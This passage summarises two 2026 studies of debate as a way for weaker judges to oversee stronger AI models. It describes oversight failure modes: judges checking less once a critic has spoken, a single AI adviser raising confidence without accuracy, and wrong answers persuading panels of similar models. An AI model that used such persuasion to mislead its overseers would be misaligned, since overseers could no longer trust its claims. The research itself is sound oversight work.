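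*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar condition from tests on programming and logic problems. Debate helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairs of models, the critic was no better than the judge and debate had no effect. The judges' rate of checking in these pairs also fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources.

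People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed. When the judges heard from a single AI adviser, they became more confident but no more accurate, which is a problem in an overseer. For weaker AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. Combining several AI judges didn't improve their accuracy overall, and in panels of similar models, wrong answers were at least as persuasive as right ones.
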